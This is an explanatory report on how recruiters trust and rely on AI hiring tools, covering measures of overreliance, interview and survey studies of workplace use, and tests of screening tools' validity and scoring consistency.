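# When recruiters rely on AI recommendations: trust and overreliance in hiring

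## What do trust and reliance mean when a recruiter uses AI?

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read often buy software to help screen them. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), one junior engineering post received 34,493 applications. Screening software may score each applicant against the job description, rank the whole pool, or recommend that a recruiter advance one person and reject another. A recommendation tool is software that does any of these things and leaves the decision to a person.

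The usual argument for leaving the decision to a recruiter is that she will catch the tool's mistakes. Whether she does depends on how she relies on the tool, since she can follow or reject its advice whether that advice is right or wrong. Reliance is separate from trust, which is her opinion of the tool.

### The stages of hiring and the people who decide

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, divides hiring into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. In job design, the hiring manager typically sets out what the post involves. The hiring manager is an employee who knows the work and often belongs to the team with the vacancy. Recruiters, who work in a human resources department or an outside agency, then source candidates by advertising the post or approaching likely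 people directly. In screening, they compare application materials with the requirements. Candidates who pass go on to interviews, and the hiring manager may then choose one of them for an offer.

Surati and colleagues also sorted the AI functions of common recruiting products by stage, and found some at every stage except the offer. For job design, products draft the description. For sourcing, they search candidate databases and may return a ranked list. At screening, the output may be a match score or a simple yes or no. One interviewee asked ChatGPT for the percentage fit between résumé and job description, and another used a software agent that approved 15% of applicants for interview. At the interview stage, products write questions, summarise the conversation and sometimes score the answers.

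In Aka and colleagues' experiments, an AI system interviewed each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes. The recruiter then received a rating of every relevant skill on a four-point scale, a composite score from 0 to 100, an automated proctoring score, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters on the platform mostly did not open the link.

Different people make decisions at different stages of hiring. On the platform that Aka and colleagues studied, generalist recruiters choose a shortlist with no fixed rule or rubric, and a hiring manager with expertise in the field then interviews those candidates and passes or fails them. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a recruitment firm where a matching tool ranks candidates, a recruiter checks the list and screens them, and the client chooses who gets an offer. A recruiter who relies on the ranking therefore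 determines which candidates the client can consider, but does not decide who is hired.

In some firms, people may make the hiring decision in name only. In *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO drew on evidence volunteered by more than 30 employers but did not audit them, so its finding is a judgement about likely practice.

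Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that a match score can represent several different decisions, such as whether a person meets the stated requirements or whether either side is likely to respond. A recruiter who reads "82% match" as "would do the job well" may be using the score for something its developers never built it to predict. AI output can also shape a decision without recommending anything. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had an AI note-taker summarise each candidate's answers, then put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. People very rarely went back to the transcript. The hiring manager in such a case depends on the software for her impression of the candidate, even though it gives her no advice to accept or reject.

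### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on trust in software borrows heavily from research on trust between people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between colleagues and managers as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. Mayer and colleagues stressed that being willing to take a risk is different from taking it.

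Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), applied the idea to machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and they treat reliance as a behaviour. In their account, a person's beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the machine also affect whether the person relies on it.

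The two definitions differ a little, since willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects them by saying that a person forms an intention by weighing her attitude against the risk she perceives. A recruiter may think well of a tool and still not want to depend on it when choosing a finance director.

In hiring, trust is an attitude, the recruiter's willingness to depend on the tool although it may be wrong. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the tool's output determine or change her decision. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the tool deserves to be depended on for a given task. Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness in people into ability, benevolence and integrity, and stressed that ability is specific to a domain. Benevolence is hard to look for in software, so Lee and See's counterparts fit better: how well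 the machine has performed, whether its process suits the situation, and what purpose its designers had. Performance is also specific to a domain, so a tool that ranks programmers well may rank nurses badly.

Each of the three can occur without the others. For example, a recruiter who hires for a call centre might have a tool that gives every applicant a match score.

- She thinks the scores are good, but this week only six people have applied and she reads all six applications without opening the tool. She trusts it and does not rely on it. Lee and See give a similar case, of operators who trust a machine but have no time to engage it.
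- The next week 900 people apply and she has two days. She suspects that the scores are poor, yet she rejects everyone below 60 because she sees no other way to finish. She relies on the tool without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues noted that a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation between people who do not trust each other.
- Suppose that the scores do in fact predict who will handle calls well, and that she neither believes in them nor looks at them. The tool is trustworthy, and gets neither trust nor reliance.

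Researchers can therefore learn little about whether recruiters follow AI from a survey in which recruiters say they distrust it, or about what recruiters think of AI from a log that shows them following it.

Lee and See also described the calibration and resolution of trust. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. People tend to misuse a machine when they trust it more than its capability warrants, and to leave a capable one unused when they trust it too little. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's capability. A recruiter with poor resolution trusts the tool about equally for posts where it does well and posts where it does badly.

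### Overreliance, underreliance and a worked example

Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Most studies use "appropriate reliance" to mean following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

Overreliance describes a decision to accept a wrong recommendation, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in people. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite finding it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that is at least as accurate, and experiments have tested how common it is. A single error doesn't establish either tendency. A recruiter who studies a file for an hour, finds nothing amiss and accepts a wrong recommendation has overrelied on the tool without showing automation bias. If she ignores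 a tool that is less accurate than she is, she is using good judgement rather than showing algorithm aversion as defined here.

Now suppose that a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right on 85 of every 100. The recruiter follows 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. Over 200 decisions, which keeps the counts whole, her record looks like this:

| | She follows | She rejects | Total |
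|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 153 | 17 (underreliance) | 170 |
| Tool wrong | 18 (overreliance) | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 171 | 29 | 200 |

She agrees with the tool in 171 of 200 cases (85.5%). Her final decision is right in 165 cases (82.5%), 153 where she follows good advice and 12 where she rejects bad advice. The employer would have done slightly better using the tool alone, which would have scored 85%, because she caught 12 of its 30 mistakes but added 17 of her own. She still looks like a careful reviewer because she overrules the tool in about one case in seven.

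How often a reviewer rejects good advice strongly affects her accuracy, because the tool gives far more good advice than bad. If she had followed 95% of the right recommendations and still accepted 60% of the wrong ones, her accuracy would have been 86.75%, slightly higher than the tool's.

### How studies measure reliance

The easiest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's output. An employer can compute it from its own records, but it cannot show overreliance because it does not separate right advice from wrong. With this tool, a recruiter who follows every right recommendation and almost no wrong ones could have an agreement rate of 85.5% and be 99.5% accurate. A recruiter who accepts all the wrong recommendations and rejects many right ones could have the same agreement rate and be only 70.5% accurate.

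Agreement is also a weak measure of reliance, because a recruiter who favours the same applicant as the tool may have reached that view unaided. To find out whether the tool changed anything, researchers ask for an initial decision before they show its advice.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used this design with lay people who answered science questions and with doctors who made diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason analyzed only the cases where the first decision differed from the AI's. The switch rate is the share of those cases in which the participant changed to the AI's answer. They measured over-reliance as the switch rate when the AI was wrong, and under-reliance as how often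 participants did not switch when it was right.

Srinivasan and Thomason recorded doctors' trust in an AI separately from their reliance on it, so they could check how the two were related. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. High trust was therefore associated with overreliance, and low trust with underreliance. These figures show an association because the doctors rated their own trust and were not randomly assigned a trust level. The task also differed from hiring in that it was medical and the doctors learned the right answer after every case, which recruiters almost never do.

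The choice of measure can change the picture considerably. Suppose that the recruiter in the example had judged all 200 applicants before she saw the tool's advice, that she was right on 140 of them (70%), and that she never changed her mind when the tool agreed with her. The same record then breaks down as follows:

| First judgement and tool | Cases | Final decision matches tool | Final decision right |
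|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Tool right, recruiter wrong | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Tool wrong, recruiter right | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 171 | 165 |

They disagreed 70 times, and she switched in 41 of those cases (59%). By Srinivasan and Thomason's measure, her over-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%, compared with 60% in the first table. Her under-reliance is 17 out of 50, or 34%, compared with 10%. The percentages differ because the two measures count different cases, although her behaviour is the same. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies counted the same cases.

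### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

When a recruiter decides, she cannot know whether the AI's advice is right. This is a problem with calling reliance appropriate only when she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. If a tool is usually right and nothing in the candidate's file suggests a mistake, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, rebuilt the definition to deal with this. They treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own and the AI's, and define reliance as a probability:

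reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's advice, given that the AI's advice differs from the person's own judgement)

For the recruiter, this is the 59% above. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. The appropriate level of reliance is how often that ideal decision-maker sides with the AI. A person over-relies if they side with the AI more often than that, and under-relies if they side with it less often.

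The shortfall from the ideal consists of reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. ("Discrimination" here means telling cases apart and has nothing to do with race or sex.) To separate the two, Guo and colleagues imagine someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does but picks the best cases for doing so.

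In the example, assume first that the files contain enough to show who is right in every disagreement. The ideal decision-maker sides with the tool in 50 of the 70 disagreements and gets 190 of the 200 decisions right. Someone who switches to the tool's answer 41 times, as the recruiter did, but only when the tool is right, gets 181. The recruiter got 165, so she lost nine decisions (190 − 181) by siding with the tool too rarely and sixteen (181 − 165) by siding with it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the ideal decision-maker's gain over the tool alone or the person alone, whichever does better. Here that gain is 190 − 170 = 20 decisions, so her reliance loss is 0.45 and her discrimination loss is 0.80. The two add up to more than 1 because she got fewer decisions right than the tool alone.

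By the usual definition, she made slightly more errors of overreliance than of underreliance, 18 against 17, but by this other definition she relies on the tool too little. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published studies. There, a person and an AI working together do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but the researchers blame people for accepting wrong advice.

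This conclusion depends, however, on the assumption that the files contain evidence of which side was right. If they contained none, the best policy would be to follow the tool every time. A perfectly rational recruiter would then accept all 30 wrong recommendations, and her overreliance would be 100% by the usual measure.

An employer should respond differently to a recruiter who follows the tool at the wrong rate and one who follows it in the wrong cases. The first may not know how accurate the tool is, and someone can tell her. The second needs information about particular cases to sort good advice from bad, which is harder to supply. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected,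 but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgement would have added almost nothing. A study with such a large gap in accuracy cannot show much about how well people and tools combine.

The framework has limits for hiring. It fits a choice between two answers, whereas a recruiter who sees a score of 70 can settle on 60. It also requires her judgement before she sees the score, which is usually in front of her when she opens the file. Asking for that judgement first can change how she relies on the AI, which is what the framework is meant to measure. In a third reanalysis, of predictions about whether defendants would be re-arrested, Guo and colleagues found that people who committed to an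 answer first had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's answer straight away.

### Why hiring seldom reveals the right answer

Apart from agreement and the switch rate, every measure above needs ground truth, an independent measure of each applicant's quality to score the decision against. A science question has a correct answer, but the natural equivalent for a job applicant is performance in the job, which an employer sees only for the people it hires.

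The gap hides mistaken rejections. If the recruiter follows a wrong "yes", the employer may eventually notice the poor hire, but if she follows a wrong "no", nobody learns that the applicant was good. Underreliance can cause the same problem, because when she rejects a strong applicant against the tool's advice, nobody finds out how he would have performed. An employer therefore cannot fill in the first table above for its own recruiters. It can count the 171 agreements and follow up the people who joined, but those people are a selected group, so how well the tool and the recruiter judged them is a poor guide to how well they judged everyone else.

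Researchers use imperfect substitutes. They can ask experts who the best applicants are, but Zhao and Wei warn that agreement among people does not guarantee a correct answer. The experts may share the recruiter's mistakes. Records of clicks, applications and replies are plentiful, but they mix up what people saw, what they wanted and whether they were qualified. So predicting past records more accurately does not show that a tool produces better hires.

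A later stage of hiring can also serve as a check on an earlier one. In one experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly divided 1,108 candidates, all of whom had completed an AI interview, between recruiters who saw the interview report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based match score. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on either shortlist without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. They passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. The standard error on that difference is 8.5 percentage points, so its size is uncertain. Two of the four authors also hold positions at micro1, the company that runs the platform. Keeping the managers blind was still important, because if they had read the report, their verdicts would have partly reflected the tool's assessment.

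Even this design measures results only for people who reached the final interview. The pass rates do not show how many candidates left off the shortlists would have passed, or how often a recruiter turned down someone the report had rated correctly. Aka and colleagues also did not observe how anyone performed once hired.

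## When do recruiters use AI recommendations at work, and when do they ignore them?

Employers rarely learn which AI recommendations were wrong, so researchers studying workplaces can seldom tell whether recruiters rely on AI appropriately, but they can find out when recruiters rely on it. Management first decides whether to adopt a tool. A recruiter then decides whether to consult it for a given vacancy and whether to follow its output. A high rate for one of these decisions does not reliably predict a high rate for the next. On a Danish job portal, for example, recruiters opened the available AI list for 37,070 of 58,765 vacancies, leaving it unopened for more than a third.

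### Two interview studies, five years apart

Much of the evidence on why recruiters use or ignore AI recommendations comes from interviews. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people for about an hour each between September and December 2025. They found 19 of them by writing to 560 people on LinkedIn who worked in hiring and reported using generative AI, such as ChatGPT. The other three joined through acquaintances and referrals. The researchers encouraged each person to reconstruct a recent hire, because people remember a particular case better than their general habits.

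For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people, most of them in North America, between June and September 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They analysed the 15 who had the most experience with AI hiring software. Eight of these discussed sourcing software, and the other seven discussed assessments, in which applicants answer questions, record videos or play games and software scores the results.

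Everyone in both samples had agreed to be interviewed, and nearly all had used such software. The interviews can therefore show how recruiters come to rely on AI or avoid it, but not how common either is. They also depend on what people were able and willing to describe. Three of the people Surati and colleagues interviewed withheld details, citing company policy, and only a few in the earlier study demonstrated their software.

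### Why employers adopt AI

Several recruiters in the 2025 interviews had little say in whether to use AI. One recruiter's company had made using AI to be more productive a corporate goal for the following year, and a leader had told each member of her team to look for more uses. Another said their company was asking them to use it. A recruitment director thought any company that didn't use AI was "gonna die". Recruiters also saw colleagues close cases faster with AI and did not want to fall behind.

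Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that AI had made applying so easy that people no longer checked whether they were eligible. One wondered why a salesperson would apply to be a content editor. The extra applications added to the pressure on recruiters to filter with AI, which gave applicants a reason to use AI to get past the filters.

How much time this saves is unclear. One director's impression was that it saved "60% of your day", while another recruiter's was that nobody's placement numbers had risen much. Some of the time saved goes into new checks. *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), by Employment Practices Solutions, cites a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. More than half of the employers had added an extra human interview.

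### How many employers screen with AI

The best academic figure for how many workplaces use AI to pre-select applications comes from Germany. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports telephone interviews with managers at 440 workplaces in 2025, about 11% of which used AI this way. The researchers drew the workplaces at random within quotas for size and sector. All had at least 50 employees and a works council, an elected body that represents staff. All were also in sectors where AI has obvious uses, so the figure for German workplaces in general is probably lower. In this sample, 62% regularly used at least one AI application. Across the European Union, 20.0% of enterprises used any AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

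Use is growing, but how fast is unclear. The share of workplaces that used or were piloting AI anywhere in human resources rose from 18% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. Among the 160 workplaces that Krzywdzinski and Wotschack reached in both years, the share rose only from 16% to 17%, so part of the overall increase may come from a change in the sample. Another 21 workplaces had tried AI in human resources and dropped it after a pilot.

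Many employers that use AI in recruiting do not screen with it. The staffing company Randstad (2025) and the ifo research institute surveyed 538 heads of human resources in Germany. Among firms that used AI in recruiting, 70% used it to write job advertisements, 33% to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% to pre-select applicants. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) cites a Rutgers University survey in which 63% of employers used one or more AI-enabled tools to recruit or make hiring decisions. That figure could include firms that use AI only to draft advertisements, and it covers only the New Jersey employers who responded.

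In a yearly benchmark of how employers treat candidates, 39% of participating North American employers used AI to screen, match or rank applications in 2025. Employers choose whether to take part, so they may not be typical. According to Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, most participants in the previous two years said they did not screen with AI, and the percentage reporting AI screening jumped when the organisers asked more specifically which kinds of AI they used. Use may have grown, but some employers may also not have thought of their matching software as AI screening in the earlier years.

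Companies that sell résumé-writing tools report much higher numbers. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a 2026 survey of US hiring managers, 73% used AI in hiring decisions. Resume Genius found that about eight in ten hiring managers used AI during recruitment, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Part of the difference arises because large employers have more managers, so they count for more in a survey of managers than in a survey of workplaces.

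The share of applicants whom AI screens is probably higher than the share of employers that use it, because large employers receive more applications and also use AI more. Among the firms in Randstad's survey that used AI in recruiting, 47% of those with at least 500 employees used it to analyse CVs, compared with 23% of those with fewer than 50.

### When recruiters consult a tool and when they work around it

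In 2020, the recruiters who avoided AI suggestions usually distrusted the data or wanted more control over the search. Two of them told Li and colleagues that sourcing software did not stay useful for long. People change jobs, so their profiles go out of date, and sites such as LinkedIn keep changing what they share with outside software.

Even recruiters who liked the AI had trouble controlling it. One sourcer trained his software by "liking" candidates, as he would songs on a music service. After he had liked several Google employees, it showed him nobody else, and he had no precise way to correct it. A warier technical recruiter used LinkedIn Recruiter and ZipRecruiter every day but wrote her own searches and re-sorted the results. She would not vote on suggested matches because she shared her employer's account and did not want to change what her colleagues saw. One candidate suggested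 as a "great match" for a Python job had used the language but had never focused on it. She had also done well by hiring people who met 75% or 80% of the requirements, and she feared that the AI would leave such people out. She noticed that the websites were removing the manual search options she depended on.

Her reasons are sensible, but they do not show that she was right to avoid the suggestions. She remembered the unlikely candidates who had thrived, but she could not know about good candidates she had missed and the AI would have found. The same caution applies to the sourcer's story about a strong candidate whom he excused from a compulsory assessment and who became his best hire.

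Recruiters who were confident in their own searching seem to have been less likely to use the suggestions. A director dropped his sourcing software because he could do the same work himself with a little more time, while a recruiter new to the job found that the software made searching surprisingly easy. Experience does not fully explain the difference, though. The sourcer who liked the Google employees had 22 years in the field and paid for a tool himself when his employer refused to.

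By 2025 much of the software had changed. Fourteen of the 22 people whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, a general chatbot that anyone can use for any vacancy, regardless of what software their employer has bought. In Germany, the share of workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to nearly 25% in 2025, according to the employment research institute IAB (2026). Because ChatGPT is so easy to access, recruiters may use it out of habit. One interviewee said it was sometimes helpful and sometimes not, but she used it "all the time". Another often just tried again later when ChatGPT wrote poor search queries.

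Some recruiters still refused to use AI for particular tasks, though they disagreed about which. A recruiter with 13 years' experience did not trust it at all for screening, and another did not want it used in the interview. One in her first year could not think of any task she shouldn't use it for. People may also be willing to hand work over to AI despite knowing its faults. Tilo (2026), in *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds*, describes a survey of more than 500 human resources professionals by the software company BambooHR. In the survey, 67% would trust AI to conduct an interview alone, although eight in ten had found biases or other problems in the language models they used.

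Recruiters in the later interviews also distrusted the applications themselves. Several had become suspicious of résumés that matched the job description exactly, and one treated words in bold type as a "yellow flag". They had some reason for suspicion, because an applicant can raise a résumé's match score by asking a chatbot to rewrite it to fit the job description. A recruiter who knows this may discount the highest scores, but the alternative may be no better. Some recruiters fell back on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks", and Surati and colleagues warn that judging candidates by cultural fit in this way could bring back the biases that many recruiters hoped AI would remove.

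### When recruiters follow the output without checking

Recruiters rely heavily on a filter when they never look at the applicants it removes. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she trusted her screening tool, so she did not need to double-check whom it had filtered out. The recruiter whose software agent approved 15% of applicants said she could "almost blindly" move those people on to interview.

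Recruiters were already using AI scores to screen out applicants in 2020. An analyst who hired interns told Li and colleagues that his firm rarely reviewed applicants in the bottom tier of scores. A manager who hired for entry-level jobs set her cut-off after seeing how many people had taken the test and how their scores were spread, to keep the productivity gain from the ranking. Such a cut-off depends partly on how much time the staff have, so an applicant with the same score could pass in a quiet month and fail in a busy one. A consultant trained in organisational psychology objected that employers should treat such scores as supplementary information and never as a hard threshold.

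Recruiters were less involved when employers had more identical jobs to fill. Li and colleagues compared four employers: an agency filling several dozen varied posts, a company with fifty or more office jobs, a multinational with a few hundred internships and another with thousands of call-centre jobs. Recruiters did the most evaluation at the agency and the least at the call-centre employer. Four cases are few, but the pattern helps explain why some recruiters in the interviews worked around AI while others followed its scores. The first group was mostly looking for scarce technical staff, and the second had too many applicants. The balance between vacancies and applicants may therefore matter more than whether a recruiter trusts AI in general.

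Nearly all the recruiters interviewed in 2025 felt they were in control of hiring decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. The recruiter who moved applicants on almost blindly said she was still in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did only what she told it. She had the authority to overrule it, but she would notice a mistake only if she looked. Similarly, most of the British employers behind the ICO's finding on solely automated decisions regarded their tools as decision support, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

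Self-reports are likely to understate how much recruiters rely on AI, because people who think of a filter as a way to save time may not mention it when a researcher asks how AI affects their decisions. One recruiter said, "I use it more than I realize". Embarrassment could also lead to underreporting, so Surati and colleagues worded some questions to make AI use sound normal.

Nobody recorded what these recruiters would have decided without AI, so we can't conclude that it changed many decisions. One story comes closer to showing a change. A chief executive did not want to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on a take-home test. The chief executive hired her, but the test result alone might have been enough.

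Most of the employers that work with Survale stress that humans make the final hiring decisions. This can be true while software turns most applicants away, since an employer rejects far more people than it hires. Estimates of how often software rejects people unreviewed vary enormously:

- In MyPerfectResume's survey, 65% said that AI rejected some applicants before any human review, and 14% said that it rejected more than half.
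- In the Resume Genius survey of about 1,000 hiring managers, which CPA Practice Advisor reported, 6% said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. A further answer, that AI screened out some candidates under rules set by humans, drew 19%.
- The trade publication HR Dive reported a company survey in which 26% required human oversight of every rejection.

Differences in wording explain some of this gap. If software rejects everyone who lacks a required licence, one manager may call it an automatic rejection and another may call it the firm's own rule. But at most 25% of managers gave one or both of the Resume Genius answers, far below 65%. The third figure covers what employers require, and recruiters may review rejections even when they don't have to. All three figures come from commercial surveys and differ too much to support an estimate.

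### How software shapes a decision without recommending anyone

Generative AI also affects hiring before anyone compares applicants. One recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team records a conversation with the hiring manager about the job, which Google's Gemini transcribes and sorts into themes. The team then uses the themes to generate interview questions and a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each candidate. He said they did not have to do much beyond that.

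Once, the seventh criterion in the rubric did not belong there. His team noticed only when they were evaluating candidates and wondered whether they should have asked about it. The resulting rankings were wrong.

This can happen even if every interviewer is careful. Suppose a rubric has nine sensible criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Ana gets 4 on all nine, for a total of 36. Ben gets 4 on eight of them and 3 on the other, for a total of 35. Now add an irrelevant tenth criterion, on which Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 5. Ben wins by 40 to 37, even though the interviewers scored both people honestly and the software never recommended him.

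The usual measures of reliance would miss this case because the tool gave no advice about either candidate. A researcher could measure the rubric's effect by giving some interviewers the AI's version and others one written by the hiring manager, then checking whether they chose different people.

AI summaries affect decisions by leaving things out. One senior recruiter has AI summarise what a candidate said about working with large clients, then puts the summary in the candidate's scorecard. If it omits a relevant project, the next reader can't tell from the scorecard and would have to go back to the transcript to find it. Users may not think of this as influence. A director said that his interview software was "completely just transcript only", yet he also used it to pull together everything a candidate had said about pay.

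Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it produces so much of the material people use to make hiring decisions. Their interviews show that recruiters use it to write rubrics and summaries, and often edit the results very little. No one has yet measured how much these rubrics and summaries change who gets a job.

### Whether recruiters lose the skill to check

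A recruiter can correct a bad summary or rubric only if she knows what a good one contains. Surati and colleagues found signs that some recruiters were losing this knowledge or never acquiring it. The chief executive who hired from ChatGPT's shortlist no longer wanted to read résumés herself, which she compared to reading a book. A recruiter who had ChatGPT write screening questions about unfamiliar technologies said she was "just reading from a prompter" and would know far more if someone trained her. The recruiter in her first year worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT, and was trying to rely on it less.

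Others had learned from the same software. One recruiter could now write a spreadsheet formula that ChatGPT used to write for her. The recruiter with the prompter also asked AI to explain new technologies in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates who might hang up if she mispronounced a term.

The researchers did not test anyone's ability to judge a résumé, with or without AI, and had no earlier results for comparison, so these findings can't show whether recruiters have lost skill. Newcomers may never have learned to do the work unaided, so "loss of skill" is the wrong description for them. Concern about unskilled recruiters predates chatbots. In 2020 one director told Li and colleagues that sourcing software mainly made up for a shortage of skill among recruiters. Such recruiters have the most to gain from a good tool, but they may also be the least able to tell whether a tool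 is any good.

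## What makes a hiring tool worth relying on, and can recruiters tell?

A recruiter can sensibly rely on a hiring tool if its scores predict something the employer cares about, stay much the same when nothing relevant in the application has changed, and are fair to different groups of applicants. All of this should hold for the job she is filling and the people who have applied. An employer can ask the vendor for evidence on each point or gather some itself, but the recruiter often sees none of it. She has only a score, perhaps a short written summary, and what her colleagues have said about the product.

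### What the score predicts

Validity is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to, so an employer first has to find out what that outcome is. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a match score that uses fixed rules to compare the job's skills with those explicitly shown in a résumé. This score measures how much of the skills list the résumé covers.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assessment company pymetrics scored applicants. They played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, so a high score meant that an applicant played like the current staff. That predicts good work only if the current staff are good at the job and the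 games measure the traits that make them good at it.

The most direct test of validity is to follow the people an employer hires. The employer scores all applicants but hides the scores from the managers who make the hires and later rate their work. Suppose that 200 people join, 100 of whom scored 90 or more, and that after a year 62 of the high scorers and 48 of the others have good ratings. The 14-point difference suggests that the score has some value, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to 28 points.

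Few employers hire 200 people for one job, and an employer that already rejects everyone with a low score cannot run this test. It would have to ask the vendor for results from similar jobs. The useful details are how many people the vendor followed, what it counted as success, and whether the managers who rated those people had seen their scores.

Researchers who have no performance records can still check whether a tool recognises a stronger résumé. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. For each of 186 advertised jobs, they generated a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made a weaker version by deleting some required qualifications and a stronger one by adding some preferred ones, so they knew which résumé in each pair was better. Guessing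 would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better résumé in 96% of pairs, while several other models scored below 95%. When two résumés had the same qualifications, the models often picked one even though they were free to decline.

Larger and newer models did better, and even newer models are now on sale. But the test was easy in one respect, because the better candidate had everything the other had and more. With real applicants, recruiters usually have to weigh trade-offs, such as longer experience against a rarer skill. Castleman and colleagues treat a high score on their test as necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring.

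### Scoring the same CV twice

For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International tried two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Its staff posed as an employer and set up ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then applied repeatedly with unchanged CVs.

Manatal scored identical applications using one technologist CV at both 55% and 78%. On Talenteria, the researchers set a rule to reject anyone scoring below 6 out of 10. Two of the legal officer's identical applications fell below 6, while others scored high enough for an interview. The software also failed to apply the rule consistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Talenteria's AI interviewer scored the same scripted answers for the legal officer post anywhere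 from 4.9 to 6.0.

This was a small test, with two candidates, two jobs and free trial accounts. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged in its reply that AI scores may vary somewhat, and noted that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to GPT-5 models, changed its scoring and let recruiters override the match score. Manatal did not reply. Customers therefore can't use the results to judge how either product performs today, but the results show that software on sale in 2026 could give the same CV both a pass and a fail.

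Other tests suggest that some models score much more consistently than others. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of 13 model variants, measured the spread of repeated scores as a percentage of their average. Some variants had a spread near zero, while the least consistent reached 29.5% on an underqualified résumé. If that résumé had averaged 40 points, its scores would typically have been about 12 points above or below that average.

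Even modest variation in a tool's scores matters near a cut-off. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, scored each application four times with nine models. On a ten-point scale, the standard deviation of the repeated scores averaged half a point or less for every model. Suppose an applicant's scores average 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the employer rejects anyone below 6. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single score will fall below the cut-off about 34% of the time. The average of four independent scores will fall below it about 21% of the time. With the same variation, an applicant who averages 7.5 would almost never be rejected.

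An employer should therefore ask how often the shortlist changes between runs, as well as how much scores vary. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It scores every CV in a pool seven times and takes the five with the highest averages as the reference shortlist. An employer can compare the top five from any single run with that list.

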